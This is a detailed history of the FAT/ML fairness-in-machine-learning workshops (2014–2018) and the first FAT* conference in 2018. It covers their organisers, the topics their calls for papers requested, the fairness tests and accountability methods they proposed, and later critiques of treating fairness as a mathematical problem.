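# The organisers of the FAT/ML workshops and the early FAT* conference

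## Starting the workshop: who ran FAT/ML from 2014 to 2018

FAT/ML (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning) was a series of five academic workshops held between December 2014 and July 2018. Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics and policy of data analysis, started it with Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist. In 2018 people from the same circle launched a separate conference, FAT* (pronounced "fat star"), now called ACM FAccT, where researchers on the social effects of artificial intelligence regularly meet.

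In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of a person writing it by hand. A bank feeds a program its old loan records, the program finds which borrowers' traits went along with repayment, and the bank scores new applicants accordingly. By 2014 similar programs were increasingly used in policing, hiring, health care and education. If the old decisions were prejudiced, the program can repeat the prejudice without anyone intending it. Deleting race from the records may not help much, because other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for it.

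Researchers in the field publish mostly at big annual conferences, such as NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). A workshop is a smaller meeting held alongside one of these conferences for a day or two. A few people propose the workshop and choose its speakers and papers, and the host conference provides the room. When ICML (2015) invited proposals, it described workshops as a way "to put a spotlight on a nascent topic". Proposals were due on 27 February, answers came on 20 March, and the workshops met in July. Two people with an unfamiliar subject could therefore hold a workshop on it within months, without first persuading the main conference's reviewers that it belonged there.

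Fairness researchers needed that route because the machine-learning conferences had no regular place to discuss their subject. The workshop book of NIPS (2014) lists 37 workshops, on everything from Riemannian geometry to particle physics, and FAT/ML's is the only title about fairness or accountability. Some researchers, including Salvatore Ruggieri in Pisa and Toshihiro Kamishima in Japan, had already published on discrimination in data mining.

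### Montreal, 12 December 2014

The first workshop ran all day on a Friday in room 514c of Montreal's convention centre. The workshop book names two organisers, Hardt of IBM Research Almaden and Barocas of Princeton. Their proposal begins with the 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama ordered at the start of 2014. The resulting White House report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, warned of "societal harms beyond damages to privacy", including unintended discriminatory effects. It recommended more "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and more research into the danger of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". Barocas and Hardt wrote that their workshop "takes up this call".

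The pitch was shrewd because the government wanted technical expertise, and people at a machine-learning conference had it. Hardt and Barocas also quoted the report's warning about an "impenetrable set of algorithms" in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on the conference website, so the pitch covered transparency as well as discrimination.

They put four sets of questions to researchers:

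- How can a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) stay accurate while getting rid of discriminatory bias, and which mathematical definitions of fairness mean anything?
- How can a classifier be powerful and still easy for people to interpret?
- Will it stay accurate once the public knows what it looks for? People who know the rule can game it.
- Are there practical ways to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy?

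Engineers could start work on any of these, as the organisers intended. They presented fairness both as a constraint on using machine learning and as a source of problems that had "novel computational solutions".

Cathy O'Neil sat on the closing panel. She was a mathematician who had left the company Intent Media in 2011 to study these questions and write a book about them. She described the day on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Two cancelled flights made her miss the opening talks, so her account starts partway through a talk by Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft. Wallach wanted social scientists to work alongside the people who build models. O'Neil liked the idea but doubted it would spread to fields like finance, which, unlike Bell Labs and Microsoft, had no history of employing social scientists.

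Michael Tschantz then presented an experiment he had run with Anupam Datta on Google's advertising. They set up browsers with no history as fake users and compared the ads each one saw. Fake men saw far more ads for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000 than fake women who were otherwise identical. The experiment could not show whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. O'Neil raised the harder problem that Google changes its system constantly, so the same test an hour later might give a different result, and it isn't obvious what a statistically significant result would mean.

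Sorelle Friedler spoke about work with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. They had defined precisely when a person's group can no longer be inferred from a dataset, and they proposed repairing data by ranking people within their own group and keeping only the percentile. A woman in the top tenth of women would then count the same as a man in the top tenth of men. O'Neil pointed out that this is essentially affirmative action, which she saw as an advantage.

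Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed an encrypted paper trail that would let an institution prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone, though the proof would not show that the procedure was fair. The closing panel included what O'Neil called "a pretty great argument" over whether credit-scoring models should be open source, and who would gain if they were.

### From Lille to Stockholm

Barocas and Hardt seem to have built their team largely by asking people who had already taken part in the workshop. The booklet of ICML (2015) lists seven organisers for the second workshop, in Lille: Barocas, Hardt, Friedler, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian and Wallach. The five newcomers had all presented work at the first workshop, in Montreal, or co-authored work presented there. FAT/ML's *Call for Papers* (2016) lists the same organisers except Scheidegger. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian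 chaired that year's program committee, which reviews submissions. Of its eleven other members, Datta and the policy consultant David Robinson had been part of the Montreal programme, and Ruggieri, Krishna Gummadi and Sara Hajian had been invited speakers for Lille.

| Year | Place and date | Host meeting | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Montreal, 12 December | NIPS | Barocas, Hardt |
| 2015 | Lille, 11 July | ICML | Barocas, Friedler, Hardt, Kroll, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian, Wallach |
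| 2016 | New York, 18 November | Data Transparency Lab conference | Barocas, Friedler, Hardt, Kroll, Venkatasubramanian, Wallach |
| 2017 | Halifax, August | KDD, a data-mining conference | No list found |
| 2018 | Stockholm, 14–15 July | ICML | No list found |

Two later accounts are partly wrong. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) leaves out New York, and *Opinion Column* (Redi and Alameda-Pineda, 2019) puts every edition at ICML. The workshop's numbering confirms that there were five editions: the New York call was for the 3rd, SoGood's *Related events* (2017) lists the 4th for August 2017, and the Stockholm call was for the 5th. The 4th workshop's location, Halifax, is inferred from its host conference, KDD, which ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017) places there from 13 to 17 August.

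The Stockholm call lists no organisers, and neither does the entry at ICML's *Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops (day 1)* (2018). No list has been found for Halifax either. The six organisers of 2016 may have continued until the end, but the lists confirm their role only for 2016.

The "federation" was a joint programme in which FAT/ML shared three days with three workshops on interpretable and explainable systems, according to the timetable in IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018). IJCAI, another large AI conference, was meeting in Stockholm at the same time. Four years earlier, FAT/ML's title had stood out from the others in the workshop book.

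### The organisers and what they brought

Barocas came to this computer-science meeting from outside the field. He had a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University and was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy; by 2016 he had moved to Microsoft Research in New York. He brought ties to law and policy, having co-organised a conference called Governing Algorithms in 2013 and won a prize at a meeting of privacy-law scholars for his work on unintentional discrimination.

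Hardt came from theoretical computer science, with a Princeton doctorate, and had moved from IBM to Google by 2016. He was used to treating fairness and privacy as properties that one can define exactly and prove things about. The pairing also suited the host conference, NIPS. In its call for the following year's workshops, NIPS (2015) promised to favour those whose organisers and speakers were "both NIPS insiders and outsiders".

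Friedler taught computer science at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and had a doctorate from the University of Maryland, where she worked on geometric algorithms. Venkatasubramanian had a similar background. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, he earned a doctorate at Stanford, worked at AT&T Research and then moved to the University of Utah, and his interests included computational geometry and data mining. Together they contributed the method of detecting and repairing bias that O'Neil heard about in Montreal, and in 2016 they took on the job of selecting papers.

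When the series began, Kroll was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Princeton, where Felten taught. He worked at the internet company CloudFlare in 2016, and a 2018 ACM FAccT committee page lists him at the University of California, Berkeley. He drew on security and cryptography, where researchers know how to prove that a program behaved properly without revealing it.

Wallach was both a researcher at Microsoft in New York and a faculty member in computational social science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015). She had a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. According to her biography for the SciPy conference (2016), she worked with political scientists, sociologists and journalists, the kind of partnership she argued for in Montreal.

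Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston with a doctorate from the University of California, Santa Barbara, sat on the 2016 program committee but isn't on any known list of FAT/ML organisers. He specialised in auditing online services from outside, by collecting what they show to different users. That work suited the New York edition, whose neighbouring events were about how data-driven systems behave "in the wild".

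### What the calls asked for

The topics that FAT/ML's organisers requested in their calls for papers changed a good deal. The Lille call, which survives on a Slovenian blog as podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), mostly continued the Montreal questions. The organisers added a practical dilemma, that a modeller may need data on race or sex to check for bias while law or decency discourages collecting it. They also asked what ethical obligations the field has when its models affect people.

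By 2016 the organisers had stated the goal of characterising and addressing the issues "with computationally rigorous methods". In the same call they asked a question that appears in neither earlier text: "Are there any dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems?" They also asked who decides what counts as fair once a program optimises for fairness, whether legal definitions are enough, and whether anyone could improve on the 80% rule. US regulators use this rule of thumb to look for disparate impact, which is a much worse outcome for a protected group under a neutral-looking rule. They compare the group's success rate with four fifths of the best-performing group's. If an employer hires half the men who apply, a rate under 40% for women is a warning sign.

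The call demanded computational rigour and also asked whether the whole exercise was dangerous. This looks awkward, and it was probably deliberate. Rigour was part of the workshop's stated purpose, however, while the danger was only one of about fifteen questions listed. A sociologist with a strong answer to that question could submit it, but might well have wondered whether the invitation was sincere.

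The organisers kept both parts in their last call, for the Stockholm workshop (FAT/ML, 2018). They asked for work that was "computationally rigorous and scientifically defensible" and repeated the question about dangers word for word. The new element was causal inference, which means estimating the effect of an intervention rather than finding what tends to occur together. For example, a school's program may predict which pupils will drop out, but the prediction doesn't show whether tutoring, money or a different timetable would keep a pupil there. The organisers gave "special emphasis" to causal work because they worried that machine learning's usual stress on prediction got in the way of useful recommendations. They also wanted definitions of discrimination that went beyond comparing outcome rates between groups, which is all the 80% rule does.

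### Four pages and no proceedings

In their calls for papers for Lille, New York and Stockholm, the organisers limited submissions to four pages plus one for references. Accepted papers went up on the workshop's website but were non-archival, meaning that this didn't count as formal publication and authors could still publish the work elsewhere.

The rule mattered in this field because computer scientists often publish in conference proceedings, while many social scientists publish in journals, which may refuse work that has already appeared formally. danah boyd, a social scientist who co-chaired a track of the later FAT* conference, called the non-archival option "key for submitting your paper to journals" when she announced that conference. In 2016 several of the organisers were guest-editing a special issue of *Big Data* on "Social and Technical Trade-Offs", and they invited submissions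 of well-developed papers to that issue as well, with a deadline six days after the workshop's.

Short papers also let the organisers review submissions quickly. For the Lille workshop, they allowed nine days between the submission deadline and the decisions, which was enough time to judge whether an idea deserved a talk or a poster but hardly enough to check a long proof.

### After Stockholm

There is no record of an edition after Stockholm. Redi and Alameda-Pineda, writing in 2019, date the series from 2014 to 2018 and say it helped give rise to the FAT* conference, but they give no reason for its end. The conference is the obvious explanation, since it offered the same people a bigger meeting of their own, but it can't be the only one, because FAT* first met in February 2018 and FAT/ML still went ahead in Stockholm five months later.

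The organisers also proposed a FAT/ML workshop for NIPS in December 2018, according to the description of that conference's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*. The people behind the two proposals had evidently talked and agreed that there was enough material for more than two days. It is unknown whether NIPS rejected the FAT/ML proposal or the organisers withdrew it.

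## What the organisers said the field was for

The organisers wrote the workshop calls together to attract submissions, so their signed essays, papers and talks are a better guide to what each of them wanted from the field. Some wanted to measure and remove bias, others wanted proof that institutions had followed their own rules, and Wallach wanted computer scientists to work with social scientists. By 2019 Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were warning against habits that their own early papers had encouraged.

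### Unfair by default

Barocas published first, posting a long article with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst in August 2014, four months before the Montreal workshop. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) responded to people who claimed that data mining takes human prejudice out of decisions. It argued that an algorithm is "only as good as the data it works with", and that the data may contain both the prejudices of earlier decision-makers and biases that run through society as a whole. A program can also find a pattern that is useful to an employer but merely reflects "preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality". Barocas and Selbst argued that American law gives limited help because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to make such predictions.

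Hardt made the case to general readers in *How big data is unfair* in September 2014. Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times* had defended predictive policing by quoting a former Chicago police computer expert, who said the program had nothing to do with race and consisted of "multi-variable equations". Hardt answered that a program can usually infer race from other facts. He then made a less familiar argument, which holds even if the records contain no prejudice.

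A learned rule generally improves with more examples, and a minority by definition supplies fewer. If the majority's patterns don't hold for the minority, the program will make more mistakes about the minority. Hardt's example was a social network trying to tell real user names from fake ones. Among white Americans, a name that nobody else has is often a sign of a fake profile. In some ethnic groups names vary much more and a unique name is normal, so a program relying on that sign would mistake real names for fake ones.

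A low overall error rate can hide this. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 users have minority names, and the program gets half of those 100 wrong and everyone else right. It makes 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%, but does no better than a coin toss for the minority. Hardt compared this to a college that tosses a coin for minority applicants and reads everyone else's application carefully.

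Hardt saw several obstacles to learning a separate rule for each group. It would require asking people which group they belong to, which many would find objectionable, and groups overlap. It is also a harder computing problem, because nobody knew an efficient way to learn an arbitrary combination of two simple rules, even where one works for the majority and the other for the minority.

The argument about sample size is sound, but it depends on the total number of examples as well as the minority's share of them. A group that makes up 5% of a hundred million records still supplies five million, and at some point more examples hardly help. The argument therefore applies best to small datasets and small groups. Hardt offered no solution, but he asked readers to distrust any claim of fairness that ignored these problems and invited them to the workshop. He postponed the question of how to define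 fairness.

Wallach's talk in Montreal that December approached the matter from the social sciences. She published a near-transcript as *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. Microsoft reported that she organised the talk around data, questions, models and findings, and urged her colleagues to look at the many smaller datasets inside a big one, "for which average-case statistical patterns may not hold". This is close to Hardt's point about minorities, but Hardt mostly asked how a program goes wrong, while Wallach also asked who should choose the questions. In *Computational Social Science ≠ Computer Science + Social Data* (2018), she wrote that we "still need social scientists" if machine learning is to be used to study society responsibly.

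### A test for bias and a repair

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian wanted something an auditor could use, so with Michael Feldman and John Moeller they started from the 80% rule. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's hiring rate is 0.6 times the men's, which is below 0.8 and so indicates disparate impact under the rule. This doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, since the employer may still plead business necessity.

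Checking the 80% rule requires a set of decisions, but in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) looked for a test that requires only the data, because a company may refuse to disclose its algorithm or be unable to explain it. They reasoned that if nobody can tell an applicant's sex from their other details, a rule that uses only those details can't treat women much worse than men.

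To make this exact, they averaged the share of men that a guesser mistakes for women and the share of women it mistakes for men. Tossing a coin gives 0.5. If the employer's decisions are used as guesses, with everyone hired called a man and everyone rejected called a woman, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are guessed wrong. The average error is 0.4, which is better than the coin. They proved that biased hiring always reveals some information about sex. If a hiring rule accepts a share β of the women and fails the 80% rule, the average error is at most 1/2 − β/8, which is 0.4625 when β is 0.3.

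The test applies this argument in reverse. The auditor trains the best available program to guess applicants' sex from their other details. If that program's error is above 0.4625, no rule that uses those details and hires 30% of the women can fail the 80% rule.

The test must use the best guesser, because a poor one would pass data that should fail. The test is also weaker where few people get hired. If the employer takes 5 of 100 men and 3 of 100 women, the ratio is still 0.6, but the average error is 0.49, almost the same as a coin toss. Feldman and colleagues recognised that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it had no intention of hiring. A failed test shows only that a biased rule is possible with these data, which is true of most data about people.

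They proposed repairing data that fail with the method Friedler had described in Montreal, which is based on people's rank within their own group. In their made-up example, women average 550 on a test and men average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high in their groups, so both receive 625. An employer who fears losing too much accuracy can choose a half repair, which would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5.

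They tried their test and repair on 118 results from a firefighters' promotion exam that had led to a Supreme Court case, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 income records. No dataset that passed the test produced disparate impact with any of three standard learning methods. At any given level of fairness, their repaired data allowed more accurate predictions than the rival methods they compared. The repair reduced accuracy somewhat, but they argued that this may be right where the accuracy came from copying past discrimination. Their proof that the repair works covers only one attribute at a time, so two repaired attributes together might still reveal a person's group.

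A more basic objection is that avoiding disparate impact takes no account of who would succeed. It is roughly the same as selecting equal shares of each group, as Narayanan noted in *Annotated reading list for COS 597E* (2017), written for a Princeton course. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt and two co-authors, proposed a different standard: of the people who would repay a loan, the same share should get one in every group. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, a lender that approves exactly those people meets Hardt's standard but fails the 80% rule, because the women's approval rate is only 67% of the men's. So by the end of 2016, people who had helped to organise the workshop series had published two definitions of fairness, and a lender could meet one while failing the other.

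### Proof without disclosure

Barocas and Kroll addressed another worry, that an institution might not follow its own rules. They wrote about it with five others, including Felten and Robinson, and presented a short version at Yale Law School in April 2016. The full article appeared in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2017.

Legal scholars had mostly asked for transparency. Kroll, Huey and colleagues replied in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that publishing source code is often unnecessary, and often not enough to show that a process is fair. Few people can read source code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. In machine learning, the code shows only the method of learning, while the decision rule comes from the data. Publishing the rule can help tax cheats avoid an audit, and publishing the data can expose people's private information. Even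 complete openness about the rule does not tell a person picked out for a search whether they were "really chosen by the rule".

They therefore aimed at what they called procedural regularity, meaning that an institution decides every case by the same rules, fixed in advance, and can prove it. Their main example was the US State Department's visa lottery. A scheme of this kind works roughly as follows:

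1. Before the draw, the department publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its program and a secret number. The string reveals neither, but if the department later switched programs, the mismatch would show. It resembles a sealed envelope left with a notary.
2. Part of the randomness comes from outside, for example from dice thrown in public, so that officials can't pick a secret number that favours a friend.
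3. After the draw, each entrant receives a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can check this piece of mathematics, and it shows that the result came from the committed program without revealing the program.

An institution could use the same tools to prove that it ignored race. Kroll and colleagues admitted that the tools do not make a rule good policy, and an official who consistently applied a prejudiced rule would pass their checks. Proof that an institution ignored race also shows less than it seems to, because other details can easily stand in for race. The tools work best where chance plays a part or people suspect favouritism, and less well against the unintended discrimination that worried Hardt.

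The organisers asked computer scientists to design systems from the start so that they could be overseen later, because the tools available while building a system are far more powerful than any added afterwards.

### Advice for the people who build systems

On 17 November 2016, the day before the New York workshop, *MIT Technology Review* ran *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, by Friedler and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studied how journalists can investigate algorithms. The article (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016) introduced five principles that they and some colleagues had been drafting "over the past several months". The full document, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, is addressed to developers and product managers.

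The principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Someone inside the organisation must be responsible for remedying harm, and people outside must have a way to seek redress. Builders should explain decisions in non-technical terms, record possible sources of error, and let third parties probe the system. They should also make sure that its decisions don't have discriminatory or unjust effects on particular groups. Some terms are deliberately vague so that the principles apply widely.

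They tried to make up for the vagueness with a social impact statement, which builders would write at the design stage, revisit before and after launch, and publish at launch. Some of its steps are concrete, such as that builders should check a random sample of their data by hand, publish the error rate, and compare the types of error across groups. But nobody was required to write a statement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the document in its catalogue of AI tools but records no use cases.

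The document has thirteen authors. Barocas, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian were FAT/ML organisers, and Wilson sat on the 2016 program committee. The other nine were Diakopoulos, Marcelo Arenas, Michael Hay, Bill Howe, H. V. Jagadish, Kristene Unsworth, Arnaud Sahuguet, Cong Yu and Bendert Zevenbergen.

The principles almost certainly came out of a seminar held from 17 to 22 July 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. All thirteen authors are among the 39 participants listed in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016). The seminar's organisers knew of several collaborations that had begun there, and the July date is consistent with "several months" before mid-November. According to the seminar report by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, Diakopoulos also proposed a first draft of a transparency standard in his talk. No document states the connection outright,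 but thirteen people from institutions in the United States, Chile and Britain are unlikely to have met there and then written the principles independently of the meeting.

### The five traps

At the seminar, a working group that included Barocas asked whether an algorithm should correct bias in its data. Abiteboul and colleagues record that the discussion kept returning to old arguments about affirmative action. The group used a model by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian that separates what a decision-maker wants to know, such as ability, from what it can observe, such as a test score. This distinction raises a problem for the repair method, because the scores alone can't show whether the test is accurate. If men and women are equally able and the test mismeasures them, the repair corrects an error, but if the test is accurate, the repair introduces one.

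Friedler and Venkatasubramanian went further in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), written with Selbst, danah boyd and the sociologist Janet Vertesi. Their target was abstraction, the computer scientist's habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They argued that this habit can make work on fairness ineffective or even harmful, and they described five traps:

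- The framing trap is to model only the algorithm when fairness depends on a larger system. A court's risk scores may be balanced between groups while judges follow them more strictly for some defendants than for others.
- The portability trap is to take a solution designed for one setting, such as hiring, and reuse it in another where fairness means something different.
- The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture fairness, when people also care about procedure and context and go on disputing what is fair.
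- The ripple effect trap is to forget that a new tool changes how people behave, and sometimes what an institution values.
- The solutionism trap is to overlook that the best answer may involve no technology.

They wanted researchers to concentrate on the process of design instead of finished solutions, and to include people and institutions in what they model.

The 2019 paper rejects the inference from "this dataset passes" to "this employer is fair", but it does not contradict the mathematics in the earlier papers. The theorem about the 80% rule still holds, and Feldman and colleagues had tied it to a legal standard without claiming that the standard was all of fairness. They had even foreseen one ripple effect, in which a company interviews women in order to defeat the test. The earlier experiments also look like a case of the portability trap, since the researchers applied one repair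 to data on firefighters, borrowers and earners without asking whether fairness meant the same for each.

The *Principles*, which Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had also signed, contradict this. They advise that anyone building an automated decision-making tool "should deploy a fairness-aware data mining algorithm". Following that advice would come very close to falling into the solutionism trap. Just above it, the *Principles* also advise builders to talk to people who know the social context, so the signatories had both ideas in 2016 and hadn't yet seen how badly they could conflict.

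Abstraction may be unavoidable, since a regulator with thousands of employers to check needs some number to look at, and a list of traps doesn't supply one. Still, evidence from industry supported the critics. Wallach and her colleagues set out to build software for measuring fairness, and had an intern, Ken Holstein, interview people at Microsoft and elsewhere about what they needed. Wallach recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast (2025) that many weren't making the kind of predictions the research assumed. They also struggled to apply its simple measures, partly because companies often found it hard to collect the data on sensitive traits that these require. The team dropped its plan to build the software and in 2019 published a paper on the gap between research and practice.

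### Where the authors stand now

Venkatasubramanian and Friedler both worked on these questions in government, at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. Venkatasubramanian helped write the nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which called for protection against algorithmic discrimination, for notice and explanation, and for access to a human alternative. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on the Blueprint, and President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

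Five months later, on 23 June, Venkatasubramanian gave the opening keynote at the FAccT conference in Athens. ACM FAccT (2025) announced it as "Are we winning yet? FAccT, AI governance, and the shape of what comes next." The conference's posts give only the title, but its subject is much broader than a test for a single dataset.

Hardt has stayed closer to the 2014 programme. Now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Hardt still studies the theory behind machine learning and automated decisions, particularly where they raise social questions.

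In the same Microsoft Research podcast, recorded around the NeurIPS conference of December 2025, Wallach said she had left the first FAT/ML workshop planning to spend about a day a week on the subject. But it took over her career, and in 2018 she became co-chair of Microsoft's internal working group on fairness. She is now concerned with how people test generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. Older programs made predictions that testers could mark right or wrong. Testers now want to measure things like "harmful content", and people disagree about what that means, much as they disagree about how democratic a country is. Political scientists and psychologists have long measured such contested ideas, and Wallach wants AI researchers to adapt their methods.

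## Turning the workshop into a conference, 2017 to 2020

By 2017 the FAT/ML organisers had gathered a community, but it had nowhere of its own to publish. Workshop papers were short and non-archival, and the workshop needed a host meeting every year. That year boyd told a mailing list of internet researchers that a new conference was emerging "after multiple years as a workshop". The conference, called FAT*, would meet at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018.

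### Longer papers and more fields

The organisers asked for papers of eight to ten pages, plus appendices of any length, and promised to publish the accepted ones as proceedings. According to ACM FAccT's call for papers, submissions were due on 6 October 2017 and decisions apparently on 17 November. That gave reviewers six weeks, compared with nine days for the Lille workshop. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were. They could object to a paper on ethical grounds, for example because it reported an experiment on unsuspecting users of a website, even if a university ethics board had approved the experiment.

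Authors chose one or more of six topics, which determined who reviewed the paper. A legal scholar's work would therefore go to people who knew the law, which a machine-learning workshop could hardly guarantee. Authors could still choose the non-archival option, and the organisers hid this choice from reviewers so it wouldn't affect their judgement. Two of the 17 papers in the published proceedings, PMLR's *Volume 81* (2018), appear only as one-page abstracts, and both came from the sort of authors the option was meant for. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles wrote one, on the legal "right to explanation", and three policy researchers wrote the other, on the limits of automated analysis of social media.

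Other workshops were in the same position as FAT/ML. ACM FAccT's home page for 2018 credits three more by name:

- FAT/Rec dealt with recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or products.
- Ethics in NLP dealt with natural language processing, meaning software that handles human language.
- Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT) dealt with investigating systems already in use.

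DAT's organisers, who included Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, scheduled it for 19 November 2016 at Columbia University, the day after FAT/ML's New York workshop. According to Princeton CITP's *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, FAT/ML was for techniques that developers could use to make their own systems fairer, while DAT was for studying other people's systems, typically from outside. DAT's organisers also planned to replace presentations with discussions, partly to help authors improve their papers for later publication.

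The organisers of FAT* welcomed extended versions of workshop papers. The first paper on the conference's 2018 programme, by Mislove and eight others, was about discrimination in targeted advertising. Three of the other papers were about recommender systems.

### New York, February 2018

Solon Barocas, by then at Cornell University, was general chair. Sorelle Friedler and Christo Wilson chaired the program committee and edited the proceedings. Amanda Levendowski and Jason Schultz of New York University were local chairs, and Joshua Kroll and Suresh Venkatasubramanian dealt with the press. ACM FAccT's committee page also lists 15 people who ran the six tracks:

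| Track | Chairs |
|---|---|
| Theory and security | Anupam Datta, Aaron Roth |
| Statistics, machine learning, data mining, language processing and computer vision | Alexandra Chouldechova, Been Kim, Dirk Hovy, Michael Kearns |
| Programming languages, databases and other systems | Aws Albarghouthi, Michael Ekstrand, Gerome Miklau |
| Visualisation, human-computer interaction and user studies | Carlos Scheidegger, Karrie Karahalios |
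| Measurement and algorithm audits | Christian Sandvig, Arvind Narayanan |
| Law, policy and social science | danah boyd, Ryan Calo |

The word "founder" doesn't appear on the committee page or in the press release, so any use of the title "co-founder" for the conference comes from another source. The record best supports giving that title to Barocas, Friedler and Wilson, who held the three senior posts and opened both days together. Wilson wasn't a known FAT/ML organiser, so the conference's leaders didn't all come from the workshop's known organisers. Kroll and Venkatasubramanian also have a reasonable claim, since they both handled the press, reviewed papers and gave tutorials.

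The evidence that Moritz Hardt and Hanna Wallach helped found the conference is weaker. Neither is on the 2018 committee list. Wallach chaired a session on computer vision and language, but Hardt doesn't appear on the programme. Hardt co-founded the workshop, but that doesn't show that he helped found the conference. Either of them may have helped plan it without holding a listed post, but we would need other evidence to show that.

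In January 2018 ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials, and expected more than 450 people. Michael Ekstrand reported in *CFP*, his call for the following year's papers, that the conference had sold out with 450 attendees and accepted 25% of submissions. At that rate, 17 papers would mean about 68 submissions.

The organisers used the tutorials to get researchers from different fields talking to each other. Two were hands-on sessions for people who wanted to try a technique, and the other four were labelled "Translating to Computer Science" or "Translating to Social Science". Elizabeth Bender of New York's Legal Aid Society, Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group and the entrepreneur Terrence Wilkerson explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists. Narayanan took social scientists through 21 definitions of fairness. Similarly, in one of the keynotes,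 the law professor Deborah Hellman discussed when and why discrimination is wrong, and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork responded.

The program committee gave two best-paper awards. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won one for working out how much accuracy a yes-or-no classifier must give up to be fairer, and for providing an algorithm to manage that trade-off. Chouldechova and three co-authors won the other for a study of the risk predictions that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when they screen hotline calls. Friedler praised the second paper for combining statistics with social context, calling it "an example of the type of work we hope FAT* continues to encourage".

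Splitting the award let the committee honour mathematics without making it the only standard. But both prizes, listed on the programme as "Technical Contribution" and "Technical and Interdisciplinary Contribution", were still for technical work. A purely philosophical paper, such as Reuben Binns's on what machine learning could learn from political philosophy, could hardly have won either.

### A political question in mathematical form

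Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University, thought the conference promising but objected to the aim of much of its research. In "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018", he called this aim the "mathematization of ethics" and gave Menon and Williamson's prize-winning paper as his example.

The argument starts from computer scientists' own proof that several definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another. Each definition gives different outcomes to different kinds of people, so choosing one means choosing who does better. Benthall concluded that this is "an inherently political question with no compelling scientific answer". The lender who can meet Hardt's standard while failing the 80% rule faces this choice and can't settle it by further calculation.

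This criticism is correct but incomplete, since people at the conference had also noticed the problem. Narayanan's tutorial was called "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics", and FAT/ML's organisers had been asking about the dangers of computational fairness since 2016. The mathematics had also helped expose the political choice, because without the proofs a company could have kept promising to be fair in every sense at once. The criticism is stronger when applied to what most of the researchers worked on afterwards.

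Benthall also thought the researchers were studying the wrong organisations. Large technology companies have commercial reasons to be unfair or unaccountable, and better software wouldn't remove those reasons, yet few of the papers criticised the companies directly. The researchers more often examined software used by city and county governments.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were an exception, and Benthall found their case awkward for a different reason. They had tested commercial facial-recognition products and found they did worse on women and people with darker skin, and worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies then improved their products, which the speakers reported with pride. Others in the audience found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance. Even if a program passes a fairness test by recognising everyone equally well, people may not want the police to have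 it.

Benthall proposed adding a "J" for justice to the conference's name, and mentioned that Michael Veale had suggested an "R" for reflexivity, the habit of examining one's own assumptions. Benthall also saw signs that the conference was already moving beyond computer science, including that "many of the committee chairs are law professors". The committee list gives little support for that claim about the chairs, since only one of the six tracks covered law, and that track had two chairs and also covered policy and social science.

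### New tracks, new sessions and a new name

That track existed before Benthall wrote, so the organisers can't have created it in reply to him. In Ekstrand's call for the 2019 conference in Atlanta, they described it as a track for "Law, Policy, and Humanistic/Critical Analysis". With this new wording, they openly invited papers of criticism.

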